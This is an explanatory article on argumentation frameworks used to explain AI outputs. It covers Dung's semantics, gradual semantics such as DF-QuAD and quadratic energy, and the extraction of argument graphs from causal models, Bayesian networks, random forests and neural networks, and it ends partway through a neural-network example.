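# Argumentation frameworks for explaining AI outputs with reasons for and against

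## How a graph of reasons produces a verdict

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasons as nodes in a graph and uses the links between them to calculate which reasons to accept or how strong each one ends up. The graph is called an argumentation framework, and its nodes are called arguments. Anything treated as a reason for or against something can be an argument, including a statement in English, a feature of a model's input, a past case or a neuron in a network. One argument can link to another as an attack, which weakens it, or as a support, which strengthens it. Researchers first built these frameworks to model debate and reasoning from incomplete information, and now also use them to explain why an AI system produced a particular output.

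The need for such explanations grew as AI systems changed. Early systems ran mostly on logic, and an engineer could follow the steps to a decision. Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021), in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the loss of that ability to the data-driven methods that spread over the preceding twenty years. Large language models (LLMs) have made decisions even harder to explain. They readily give reasons for their answers, but according to Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, their internal reasoning remains approximate and largely opaque, so people have trouble verifying what they produce. A loan officer deciding whether to act on the output "will repay" needs to know the reasons for and against it, and how one side outweighed the other.

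The most familiar kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature one signed number for its effect on the output; SHAP is the best-known method. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, point out that an attribution resembles an argument graph because it connects inputs to an output through weighted positive and negative links. But the graph is very flat, and a list of signed numbers cannot show that one reason counts for little because another undermines it, which is often what a person checking a decision wants to find out.

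Čyras and colleagues also distinguish post hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, and much of the later debate depends on this distinction. A post hoc explanation is a graph constructed afterwards as a complete or approximate account of a model that wasn't built to reason with arguments. An intrinsic explanation is the structure from which the system computed its decision. Vasileiou and colleagues give a medical example of the intrinsic kind. A system recommends a medicine because the symptoms match a condition and the medicine treats that condition. A physician then adds an argument that the patient has a contraindication, and this argument attacks the one about treatment. The system recomputes the whole graph and may reverse its recommendation.

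Post hoc and built-in graphs differ in how far they can guarantee faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed, regardless of how convincing it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistically strict. The faithfulness of a post hoc graph has to be measured. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, regard a built-in graph as faithful by definition. This is correct for the step from the graph to the verdict, but if an LLM wrote and scored the arguments, the graph doesn't explain why the LLM wrote those arguments or chose those scores.

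### Attacks only

The theory in its present form goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), he set out to give a scientific account of the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. It is called abstract because the calculation uses only the attacks and ignores what the arguments are about.

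A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, between them, its members attack every attacker of that argument. Every set, even the empty one, therefore defends an argument that has no attackers. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that one accepts by starting from the unattacked ones and repeatedly adding whatever the accepted arguments defend. Formally, let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. In a finite framework, applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, eventually reaches the grounded extension, which is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. It is unique and always conflict-free.

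Dung's own example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, over who is blocking negotiations:

- i₁: my government cannot negotiate with yours, because yours does not recognise mine.
- a: your government does not recognise mine either.
- i₂: but your government is a terrorist government.

Here i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. In the first round, only i₂ enters the set, since nothing attacks it. In the second round, i₁ joins because i₂ attacks its only attacker, a. The third round adds nothing, because a could join only if the set attacked both i₁ and i₂, and it attacks neither. The grounded extension is {i₁, i₂}, so I wins the exchange.

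If A answers the charge with a fourth argument, j, which attacks i₂, the first round admits only j. The second round adds nothing, because j defeats i₂ but i₁ and a still attack each other, and j attacks neither. The grounded extension is therefore {j}. A has had the last word but has not won the point, since the reply only restores the stand-off that existed before the charge of terrorism.

This behaviour is deliberately cautious. Dung illustrates it with a standard puzzle in which one argument is that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that he is an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a bolder alternative, the preferred extension, which is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and cannot be enlarged without losing one of those properties. The Nixon case has two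 preferred extensions, one for each conclusion. Neither result helps much when someone has to decide now, so people who apply the theory usually add a way to break ties. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) does this for fact-checking by scoring the credibility of each piece of evidence. When two pieces contradict each other, only the more credible one attacks. Attacks therefore always run from higher to lower credibility and cannot form a cycle. Two contradictory pieces with equal scores do not attack each other, so the grounded extension can contain both.

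The other limitation is that an abstract framework does not check whether its arguments are true. In the quarrel, i₂ prevails because nobody replied to it, and it would still prevail if it were slander. The framework only works out what follows from the arguments and attacks it is given, so the verdict depends entirely on their quality.

### Support and base scores

In an invented loan decision, the claim is that the applicant will repay. Argument s, that the applicant has held the same job for nine years, supports the claim. Argument a, that the applicant missed two payments last year, attacks it. Argument b, that the bank's payment system was down on both dates, attacks argument a.

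In an abstract framework, b attacks a, and a attacks the claim. The grounded extension contains b and the claim, which b defends against a, so the officer learns that the claim is accepted. But the nine years in one job (s) have no effect on this result, because s attacks nothing, and the story about the payment system (b) counts as fully as if someone had checked it.

A bipolar argumentation framework can include s because it allows supports as well as attacks. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch*, cites user studies in which support matched how people reason and differed from defence, where an argument helps another by attacking its attackers, as b does. The meaning of support is less settled than that of attack, and Vassiliades and colleagues report several readings from earlier work. On the deductive reading, anyone who accepts the supporter must also accept what it supports. On the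 necessity reading, nobody can accept the supported argument without accepting its supporter. On the evidential reading, arguments need support before the other participants in a discussion will accept them. The nine years in one job fit none of the strict readings well, because they make repayment more likely but a person could accept either statement without the other.

For looser reasons like these, researchers mostly use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. In a QBAF, every argument also has a base score, usually between 0 and 1, for its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A rule called a gradual semantics then calculates each argument's final strength from the base scores and links. In the loan case, the claim starts at 0.5, which is neutral, s at 0.8, a at 0.6, and b at 0.5 because nobody has confirmed the outage yet.

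These base scores come from various sources. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, scores an expert's argument by the share of the expert's past assessments that turned out true. To keep short records from having too much influence, one can add imaginary past cases, half true and half false. An expert with five true and two false assessments then scores about 0.67 with one added case of each kind, and about 0.56 with ten of each. Other systems take base scores from votes or from the sentiment of reviews. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask an LLM to rate LLM-generated arguments. They concede that an argument's intrinsic strength is quite subjective, and they test the ratings by whether the resulting verdicts are correct, not by comparing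 them with human ratings.

### Two rules for computing strength

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy are two commonly used gradual semantics. Both handle one argument at a time, combining its attackers and supporters into a single balance. They then raise the argument above its base score if support outweighs attack, or lower it if attack outweighs support.

DF-QuAD is short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed it in 2016 to cure a fault in an older rule, QuAD. Under QuAD an opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters could have strength 0, and a single very weak supporter could then lift it abruptly to a comparatively high value. DF-QuAD removes the jump. Write β for the base score of an argument, x₁ to xₙ for the strengths of its attackers and y₁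 to yₘ for those of its supporters. The rule first combines each side:

Att = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

Sup = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) … (1 − yₘ)

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The strength is then

β − β × (Att − Sup), if Att is at least as large as Sup

β + (1 − β) × (Sup − Att), if Sup is larger

The factor β in the upper line is the distance from the base score down to 0, and 1 − β in the lower line is the distance up to 1. The balance between the two sides determines what fraction of that distance the strength moves from the base score, so it always stays between 0 and 1.

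Quadratic energy, which Potyka introduced, adds strengths up where DF-QuAD multiplies. The balance is the "energy" of the argument:

E = (y₁ + … + yₘ) − (x₁ + … + xₙ)

A second function converts the energy into a fraction between 0 and 1:

h = E² ÷ (1 + E²)

The argument's strength is β + (1 − β) × h if E is positive, β − β × h if E is negative, and its base score β if E is 0.

In a graph without cycles, the calculation takes a single pass, beginning with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. In the loan case those are s and b, which keep their base scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Next comes a, whose only attacker is b, so its strength under DF-QuAD is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The claim then has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.3, so its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75.

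Under quadratic energy, argument a has an energy of −0.5, so h is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2. Argument a therefore keeps more of its strength, ending at 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The claim's energy is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, which gives an h of about 0.093 and a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.093, or about 0.546.

| Argument | Base score | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: nine years in the same job | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
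| b: payment system was down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a: two missed payments | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| claim: applicant will repay | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.546 |

From the same graph and the same scores, DF-QuAD produces a fairly confident yes, while quadratic energy produces a score barely above neutral. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) makes the difference easy to trace by splitting each rule into an aggregation step, which forms the balance, and an influence step, which applies it. Aggregation makes no difference in the loan case, because no argument has more than one attacker or more than one supporter, and adding or multiplying a single number gives the same result. The difference therefore comes entirely from influence. DF-QuAD applies the balance as it stands. Quadratic energy squares it first, and squaring a number below 1 makes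 it smaller, so modest imbalances lose most of their effect. This happens twice. Argument b lowers a's score less, which leaves s with a stronger opponent, and the claim then responds weakly to the lead that s still has.

The difference is clearest if the officer confirms the outage with the IT department, which raises b to 1. Under DF-QuAD, the score for the missed payments drops to 0 and the claim rises to 0.9. Under quadratic energy, the missed payments only fall to 0.3 and the claim reaches 0.6, because an energy of −1 gives h a value of one half. Under that rule, a lone attacker can remove at most half of an argument's base score, however certain the attacker is. An officer who has just shown that an objection was baseless would find it odd to read an explanation in which the objection keeps half its base score.

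Quadratic energy can give the claim a higher score than DF-QuAD when one side has more arguments. If b is back at 0.5 and the applicant has two supporting arguments of strength 0.8, DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.83 and quadratic energy gives 0.778. With a third such argument, DF-QuAD gives 0.846 and quadratic energy gives 0.893. DF-QuAD combines arguments by multiplication, so each additional one adds less. Quadratic energy adds up their strengths, so the total keeps growing, and squaring it favours the larger side once the energy passes 1.

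Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that, under DF-QuAD, a single attacker or supporter of strength 1 brings the total for its side to 1, regardless of the other arguments on that side. Potyka considers this a weakness because it makes those other arguments irrelevant. But Potyka grants that changing an argument's strength in direct proportion to the balance between the two sides gives results that are easy to interpret, which is particularly important for explanations.

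The choice of rule can reverse a verdict. Freedman and colleagues label a claim true when its strength is above 0.5. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of 0.9 and two attackers of 0.5 each. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into 0.75, less than the supporter's 0.9, so the claim ends at 0.575 and is labelled true. Quadratic energy adds the attackers up to 1.0, more than 0.9, so the claim ends at about 0.495 and is labelled false. The rules differ on whether two middling objections outweigh one good reason, which reasonable people also disagree about.

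Theory can exclude some rules for calculating strengths, but it doesn't identify a single best one. *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2019) shows that many of the properties in the literature follow from two general principles. Balance requires that an argument's strength differs from its base score only when its attackers and supporters are unequal. Monotonicity requires that strengths move in the expected direction when scores, attackers or supporters change. A rule that met neither principle would be useless for explanation, because nobody could predict the effect of a correction. Choosing among rules that satisfy these principles requires judgement about the case in hand, and an explanation that gives strengths to three decimals without naming the rule conceals that judgement.

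Graphs with cycles are harder to evaluate because no argument can be calculated first. Potyka lets all strengths change at once over time. Supporting arguments raise an argument's strength towards 1, attacking arguments lower it towards 0, and its base score pulls it back, until the three effects balance. In 2018 nobody had proved that they always do, but no counterexample was known. Many explanation systems avoid the issue by allowing only trees, in which every argument has exactly one route to the claim.

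### Which side an argument is on

When a graph has more than one layer, a reader cannot tell whether an argument helps the claim from the first link on its path alone. In the loan case, argument b is an attack, but it helps the applicant. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, classify an argument by counting the attacks, but not the supports, on a path from it to the claim. An even number, including zero, makes it a pro argument, and an odd number makes it a con argument. So s is pro because its path has no attacks, a is con because its path has one, and b is pro because its path has two.

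An argument can be both pro and con if several paths lead from it to the claim. Suppose the outage had also corrupted the employment records, so that b attacked both a and s. Then b would be pro by way of a and con by way of s, and we would have to calculate the claim's strength to see which effect is larger. Under DF-QuAD, that strength is 0.6 without b, 0.75 if b attacks only a, and 0.55 if b attacks both, so in the last case b weakens the claim on balance. In a tree, each argument has only one path to the claim, so the arguments divide into a list of pros and a list of cons.

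Rago, Li and Toni study exchanges in which a machine and a human take turns adding arguments and links to a shared graph. They prove that under DF-QuAD, the claim can gain strength in someone's evaluation only if a new pro argument has appeared, and can lose strength only if a new con argument has. A new pro argument may have no effect, however, and base scores determine the size of any effect. In their example, the human starts with the claim at a strength of 0.712, and the machine then adds an argument that supports an attacker of the claim. If the human gives the new argument a base score of 0.2, the claim's strength falls to 0.648 and the human still accepts the claim, but with a base score of 1 it falls to 0.432 and the human rejects the claim. Two people can therefore agree on every argument and link but reach opposite verdicts because they give one argument different base scores.

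Rago, Toni and colleagues illustrate QuAD with an engineering design case about how to control the ventilation in a building. Each of the two options is a claim with its own arguments. Two arguments support central control by a building management system, that it saves energy and that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple, elderly people who struggle with them will probably have carers, and the building is aimed at young professionals. One argument supports user control, that it gives greater satisfaction, and one attacks it, that negligent users may cause losses.

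With every base score at 0.5, central control scores about 0.766 and user control 0.5. DF-QuAD and the older QuAD rule give the same figures because the graph contains nothing that triggers the jump. The three attacks reduce the argument about elderly occupants to 0.0625, and without it central control would still score 0.75. The recommendation therefore rests almost entirely on energy saving, so an engineer who doubts the recommendation should examine that argument first. Larger graphs need systematic methods for attributing a claim's strength to individual arguments.

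A graph with strengths on its nodes is not yet an explanation that an ordinary user can follow. Rago calls such frameworks insufficient on their own and treats them as material from which a system can produce a text, a table or a conversation. Researchers hold three views on where the graph should come from and what the person should receive. Some think it should be drawn from an existing model, with neurons or features as its arguments, so that people can keep using the model and see its reasons for and against. Others think the system should build the graph first and compute the decision from it, an approach Freedman and colleagues have put into practice. Yin and colleagues argue that people should get the evidence for and against each option and reach the verdict themselves.

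## The view that a trained model can be read as an argument graph

Reasons can be extracted from an existing model by drawing an argument graph from the model itself. Antonio Rago and Francesca Toni at Imperial College London, Pietro Baroni at the University of Brescia and several colleagues have done this for several kinds of model. They start from the observation that many models already calculate with quantities that raise or lower other quantities. A predicted film rating rises when the viewer likes the lead actor, and the probability of a disease falls when a test comes back negative. Raising a quantity resembles supporting an argument, and lowering it resembles attacking one.

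Rago also argues from psychology, citing Mercier and Sperber, cognitive scientists who claim that all human reasoning is argumentative, and older work which found that most statements in explanations are argumentative too. A more practical argument is that developers can give users one style of explanation for very different models, which may also suit regulators. The psychological argument is the weakest part of the case because it concerns how people reason with each other, and only experiments can show whether people find a graph of a model's variables equally natural.

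### The extraction recipe

*Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) sets out a general method, which Rago calls forging. The first step is to choose which parts of the model may count as arguments and list which parts feed directly into which others. These connections are only candidates for links, since they show that one quantity affects another but not whether the effect is positive or negative.

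In gradual semantics, someone normally specifies which arguments attack or support which others, applies a rule such as DF-QuAD to calculate their strengths, and checks that the strengths behave sensibly, for instance that a stronger attacker never makes its target stronger. A trained model contains numbers but no labelled attacks or supports. To read it as an argument graph, the method treats those numbers as strengths produced by an unknown gradual semantics, and works out which connections would have to be attacks, and which supports, for the sensible behaviour to hold. The properties that theorists used to judge a semantics become tests for classifying links, and Rago and colleagues call a set of such tests an explanation mould.

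Finally, the method takes the input being explained and applies the tests to every candidate connection. Connections that pass a test become attacks or supports, and the method discards the rest.

The property in their main example is reinforcement. With everything else held fixed, X attacks Y for a given input if it meets these conditions:

- raising X above its present value never raises Y;
- lowering X below its present value never lowers Y;
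- at least one of these changes does move Y, in the opposite direction to X.

The test for support is the mirror image, with Y moving in the same direction as X.

### A causal model with four variables

In a structural causal model, some variables get their values from outside the model, and equations compute the others from them. Rago and colleagues use the example of a group deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. Two variables get their values from outside: *spelling*, which is 1 if the menu spells "margherita" correctly, and *pineapple*, which is 1 if the pizzas have pineapple. The variable *Italian*, which represents whether the pizzeria seems authentic, is 1 only when *spelling* is 1 and *pineapple* is 0. The variable *enter* copies *Italian*.

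When a menu has the correct spelling and no pineapple, *Italian* and *enter* are both 1. The only possible change to *pineapple*, from 0 to 1, lowers *Italian* to 0, so *pineapple* attacks *Italian*. The only possible change to *spelling*, from 1 to 0, also lowers *Italian* to 0, so *spelling* supports it. By the same test, *Italian* supports *enter*. *Pineapple* is an attacker even though no pizza on the menu has any, because the link describes what adding pineapple would do.

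If the menu has the correct spelling but also pineapple, *Italian* is 0. Removing the pineapple would raise it to 1, so the attack from *pineapple* remains. But misspelling the word would leave *Italian* at 0, so *spelling* fails the third condition and its link disappears for this restaurant.

Rago and colleagues prove that, once someone has chosen the arguments, each input has exactly one such graph, with no cycles and no link that is both an attack and a support. When all variables are 0 or 1, flipping any attacker or supporter also flips its target. The group can therefore see from the first graph that either a misspelling or some pineapple would have kept them out.

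Because the test changes one variable at a time, it misses both faults when a menu has them together. Correcting only the spelling or removing only the pineapple leaves *Italian* at 0, because the other fault remains. Neither variable passes the test, so the graph for the restaurant with the most faults contains no reasons against it. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not cover effects that need several changes at once, and suggest that other moulds may be needed.

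Effects that change direction cause a similar gap. Suppose a model gives health scores of 1, 3 and 2 for low, medium and high body weight. For someone of low weight, moving to either of the other levels raises the score, so weight supports health. For someone of high weight, moving to medium raises the score but moving to low reduces it, so the graph has no link from weight to health, even though this person could improve the score by losing some weight.

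### Complete and approximate mappings

Čyras and colleagues divide post hoc graphs into those that represent the model completely, so that its output can be recovered from the graph, and those that only approximate it. One of their examples of a complete mapping is PageRank, the algorithm that scores web pages by the links between them. Pages and links become arguments, and the PageRank calculation itself determines their strengths, so nothing is lost. The graph also shows that a page's outgoing links compete for the score it passes on.

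The pizzeria graph is approximate because it keeps the direction of each effect but discards the equations. A second group might think a place seems Italian if its menu either is spelt correctly or includes pineapple, but not both. For the menu with correct spelling and no pineapple, the reinforcement test gives the same graph as before. But the second group would accept a misspelt menu with pineapple and the first would not, so someone who has only the graph cannot tell which rule produced it. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* therefore asks that any explanation method either guarantee that it captures the relationships a model has learned or include a way to detect when it does not.

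### Film reviews and recommendations

The film site Rotten Tomatoes scores each film by the percentage of critics who reviewed it positively. Cocarascu, Rago and Toni called this score arguably over-simplified in *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents* (2019) and looked for an aggregate that could be explained. The arguments in their graph are the film, its features (such as the acting) and the parts of those features (such as individual performances). Language software estimates the critics' sentiment about each argument, and that estimate becomes the argument's base score. The candidate links run from each part to the whole it belongs to.

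Rago describes a rule for signs in which a well-reviewed part supports a well-reviewed feature and a badly reviewed part attacks it. If critics dislike the feature as a whole, the signs reverse. Suppose they dislike a film's acting but praise its lead. The acting then attacks the film and the lead's performance attacks the acting, so the lead's performance is a pro argument for the film. If critics also dislike the villain's performance, it supports the complaint about the acting and is a con argument. Without the reversal, praise for the lead would strengthen an attack on the film.

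Čyras and colleagues list this system as intrinsic because it computes its aggregate from the graph, but the graph does not explain the site's own percentage.

Recommender systems are closer to the original idea of reading a graph out of a model. Čyras and colleagues describe one that predicts a user's rating of a film partly from other users' ratings and partly by passing ratings along the connections between films and their aspects, such as actors. The films and aspects are the arguments. A connection becomes a link if it satisfies chosen properties of a gradual semantics, much as in the pizzeria example. A link can be an attack, a support, or a third type that pushes a rating towards the neutral value. The mapping is approximate because the graph simplifies how ratings spread. A later version uses only attacks and supports and lets users give feedback, which, according to Rago, is guaranteed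 to change the recommendations in an intuitive way.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Forensic experts use such networks to weigh evidence, but judges and lawyers struggle to follow them. *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its solution with a small criminal case. The five variables are whether the suspect committed the crime, had a motive, has an identical twin and matches the DNA sample, and whether a psychologist reports a motive.

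The probabilities in the network's tables imply that the chance of guilt is 3.45% before any evidence and about 78% after a DNA match. If the suspect then turns out to have an identical twin, the chance falls back to 3.45%, because the twin would produce a match anyway. The network's arrows would mislead a reader into counting the twin as evidence of guilt, because a twin makes a match more likely and a match makes guilt more likely.

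The first phase of the method avoids this by building a new graph outwards from the claim. It connects each variable to its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, and blocks any path that goes from an effect to another of its causes. The twin therefore gets its own link to the crime. The second phase adds the observations, removes branches that contain no evidence, and builds arguments for both values of each remaining variable. Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and the one with more probabilistic support wins.

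Timmer and colleagues put the evidence on both sides into one argument, since probability theory weighs all the evidence together, and read it as "because or despite". In their example, the suspect was at the scene *because* the DNA matches, *despite* a witness who says otherwise. The links from evidence to conclusion have no sign, so the argument does not mark which premises support the conclusion and which oppose it. Čyras and colleagues class the mapping as approximate.

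How one measures support also matters. Timmer and colleagues try two measures. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a conclusion is true and if it is false, and the posterior odds compare how probable the conclusion and its opposite are given the evidence. They apply both to a real lawsuit over a car crash, in which the passenger accused the driver of speeding and the driver said that the passenger, who was drunk, had pulled the handbrake. The likelihood ratio for "not speeding" is only 2.8, but the posterior odds are about 280,000 to 1, mostly because speeding has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 in the network. The measures disagree on whether the driver lost control, with the likelihood ratio slightly in favour, at 1.25, and the posterior odds heavily against. A judge could therefore receive contrary intermediate conclusions from the same network and evidence.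 The likelihood ratio also limits the method to variables with two values.

*A framework to explain Bayesian models* criticises this line of work for treating interactions between arguments only superficially. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) instead scores the effect of each inference step and uses the scores to decide when a complex argument can be split into simpler ones.

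### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree amounts to a set of if-then rules, exactly one of which applies to any input. In *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) convert a forest into a graph with three layers. The bottom layer has an argument for each feature value that the forest can distinguish, so if the trees only test whether a patient is over 35, there are two arguments for age. The middle layer has an argument for each rule, and the top layer has one for each class.

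The rules determine which relations are attacks and which are supports, so there is no need to vary the input and observe the output. Different values of the same feature attack each other. A value attacks every rule whose conditions it contradicts, and each rule supports the class it leads to and attacks the other classes. Arguments have no base scores. A class is accepted when its accepted supporters outnumber its accepted attackers, which reproduces the vote.

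Potyka and colleagues prove that every way of accepting or rejecting all the arguments under these rules corresponds to a group of inputs that the forest treats alike, and that every such group has a counterpart unless its vote is tied. Counting supporters against attackers works best for forests with two classes. With three classes, a class can win with three of seven trees if the other four split evenly, but its argument would be rejected because it has three supporters and four attackers. With more than two classes, either the winning class needs an outright majority or the counting method has to change.

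The graph can be used to find which features are sufficient or necessary for an answer. In the paper's example of a medical forest with two trees, symptom B and an age of 35 or less are together sufficient for a positive diagnosis, though neither is sufficient alone. The absence of symptom A is necessary for a negative diagnosis, because the first tree votes positive whenever A is present, so negative votes can at most tie.

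Exact answers are hard to compute for large forests. Even deciding whether a forest can produce a tie is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Potyka and colleagues therefore translate the graph into a Markov network, a probability model that multiplies many small factors together. They then draw groups of inputs at random, run the forest on them and count how often a reason and an answer occur together. The reasons a person receives are therefore estimates, even though the graph is exact.

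In a forest trained on data about mushrooms, a foul odour was 99% sufficient for the answer "poisonous". This percentage gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real mushroom has. For a forest trained on measurements of iris flowers, one of the reasons was a petal length between 5.0 and 5.14, a range so narrow that a reader learns little from it about how the forest classifies irises in general.

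### What a graph adds to SHAP

SHAP already lists which features count for and against an output and the size of each effect, which raises the question of what a graph adds. The pizzeria example allows a direct comparison. For each feature, SHAP averages the effect of revealing its value over every order in which the features could be revealed. If the four possible menus are equally common, the average value of *Italian* is 0.25, and the SHAP values add up to the difference between the actual output and that average.

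| Menu | *Italian* | Link from *spelling* | Link from *pineapple* | SHAP, *spelling* | SHAP, *pineapple* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no pineapple | 1 | support | attack | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Correct, pineapple | 0 | none | attack | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Misspelt, no pineapple | 0 | support | none | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Misspelt, pineapple | 0 | none | none | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In the first row *pineapple* is an attacker but has a positive SHAP value, because SHAP gives credit for its absence. SHAP does better in the last row, where it divides the blame equally between the two faults and the graph has no links. But the SHAP values for *enter* are identical to those for *Italian*, and only the graph shows the intermediate step, that the group cared about pineapple because it made the place seem inauthentic.

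Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Their example classifier predicts rain from temperature and air pressure, then uses rain, wind and temperature to predict whether people will play outside. On a day with low pressure, it predicts rain and no play. In their graph, low pressure supports rain, and rain supports no play. SHAP and LIME, another feature attribution method, connect the weather readings directly to the final prediction and leave out rain. When rain is treated as an output, LIME also gives wind a negative effect on it, although wind cannot influence rain in this classifier.

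Rago and colleagues then compared the signs in their graphs with SHAP's on nine classifiers. In one version of their test, a value counts as a support if it makes the conclusion more probable than the alternative values do on average. With this version, agreement was between 95% and 97% on three classifiers that have no intermediate variables. For models like these, the graph adds little to SHAP and omits the sizes of the effects, which Rago and colleagues leave to future work. Agreement was only 54% on another such classifier, for the COMPAS data on reoffending, mainly because SHAP gave no effect to almost half of the links. It fell to 9% on a medical network with 13 predicted variables because SHAP connects only inputs and outputs, so this result is not evidence that either explanation is better.

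*Explaining Classifiers' Outputs with Causal Models and Argumentation* (Baroni, 2023) reports that its method has advantages over a popular one on Bayesian and neural network classifiers, including in finding changes that would alter the output. Rago identifies the popular method as SHAP and says the advantage holds only under certain conditions.

Potyka and colleagues have a different objection to feature scores, which is that a single number per feature cannot express a joint effect, such as an interaction between two drugs. Their own graphs can express one because each rule is an argument that depends on several features at once. For other graphs, this depends on what the model computes between input and output. Suppose the pizzeria model first counted the faults on the menu and then set *Italian* to 1 only if there were none. Every menu would get the same answer as before, and the SHAP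 values would not change. But for the menu with both faults, under the reinforcement test, *pineapple* would now support the fault count, *spelling* would attack it, and the count would attack *Italian*. The graph, which previously had no reasons against the restaurant, would then contain both.

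## Neural networks as argument graphs

An argument graph can show more than a list of feature scores when a model computes intermediate quantities, and a neural network computes many. The simplest kind is the feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron, which arranges its units, called neurons, in layers. The first layer holds the input features, one or more hidden layers follow, and the last layer holds the output. Each neuron multiplies the values of the neurons in the previous layer by weights, adds the results to a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the total to get its own value, or activation. Training sets the weights and biases.

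Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that this calculation is itself a gradual semantics. In a feed-forward network, the sign of each weight determines in advance whether a connection is an attack or a support, and the links are the same for every input. The pizzeria model needed a test to classify its connections, and the classification could change from one menu to the next.

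### The exact translation

Potyka works with networks that use the logistic activation function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

φ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Every neuron becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The weight stays on the link and determines how heavily it counts, so Potyka calls the result an edge-weighted QBAF. A neuron's bias becomes the base score β of its argument. The two are the same quantity on different scales, because the bias is the log-odds of the base score:

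bias = ln(β ÷ (1 − β))

A bias of 0 therefore corresponds to a base score of 0.5, and a negative bias to a lower one. Input features have no bias, and their values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, serve as their base scores. If the attackers and supporters of an argument have strengths s₁ to sₙ, and their links have weights w₁ to wₙ, the argument's strength is

φ(ln(β ÷ (1 − β)) + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

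A feed-forward network has no cycles, so a single pass from the inputs to the output computes the strength of every argument. This pass performs the same arithmetic as the network does when it processes an input, so each argument's strength equals the activation of its neuron.

The formula is easier to follow in odds, where a strength of 0.75 is 3 to 1. An argument starts with the odds of its base score, and each link multiplies those odds by e^(ws), which is above 1 for a support and below 1 for an attack. With weights of 1 for supports and −1 for attacks, this rule gives the claim in the loan case a strength of 0.58, between the 0.546 from quadratic energy and the 0.75 from DF-QuAD.

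Nobody designed neural networks to treat reasons sensibly, so Potyka checked the rule, with all weights set to 1 or −1, against 14 properties that theorists want from a gradual semantics. One is that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The rule fully satisfies 13 of the properties and does better than DF-QuAD. It only partly satisfies the other, that enough strong attackers or supporters can bring any argument's strength close to 0 or 1, because a base score of exactly 0 or 1 never changes.

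### A network with two hidden neurons

A small network illustrates the translation. It has two inputs (x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1), two hidden neurons and one output.

| Argument | Links into it, with weights | Bias | Base score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none | – | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | none | – | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | support from x₁ (2), attack from x₂ (−1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| h₂ | support from x₁ (1), support from x₂ (1) | −2 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
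| output | support from h₁ (3), attack from h₂ (−2) | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.667 |

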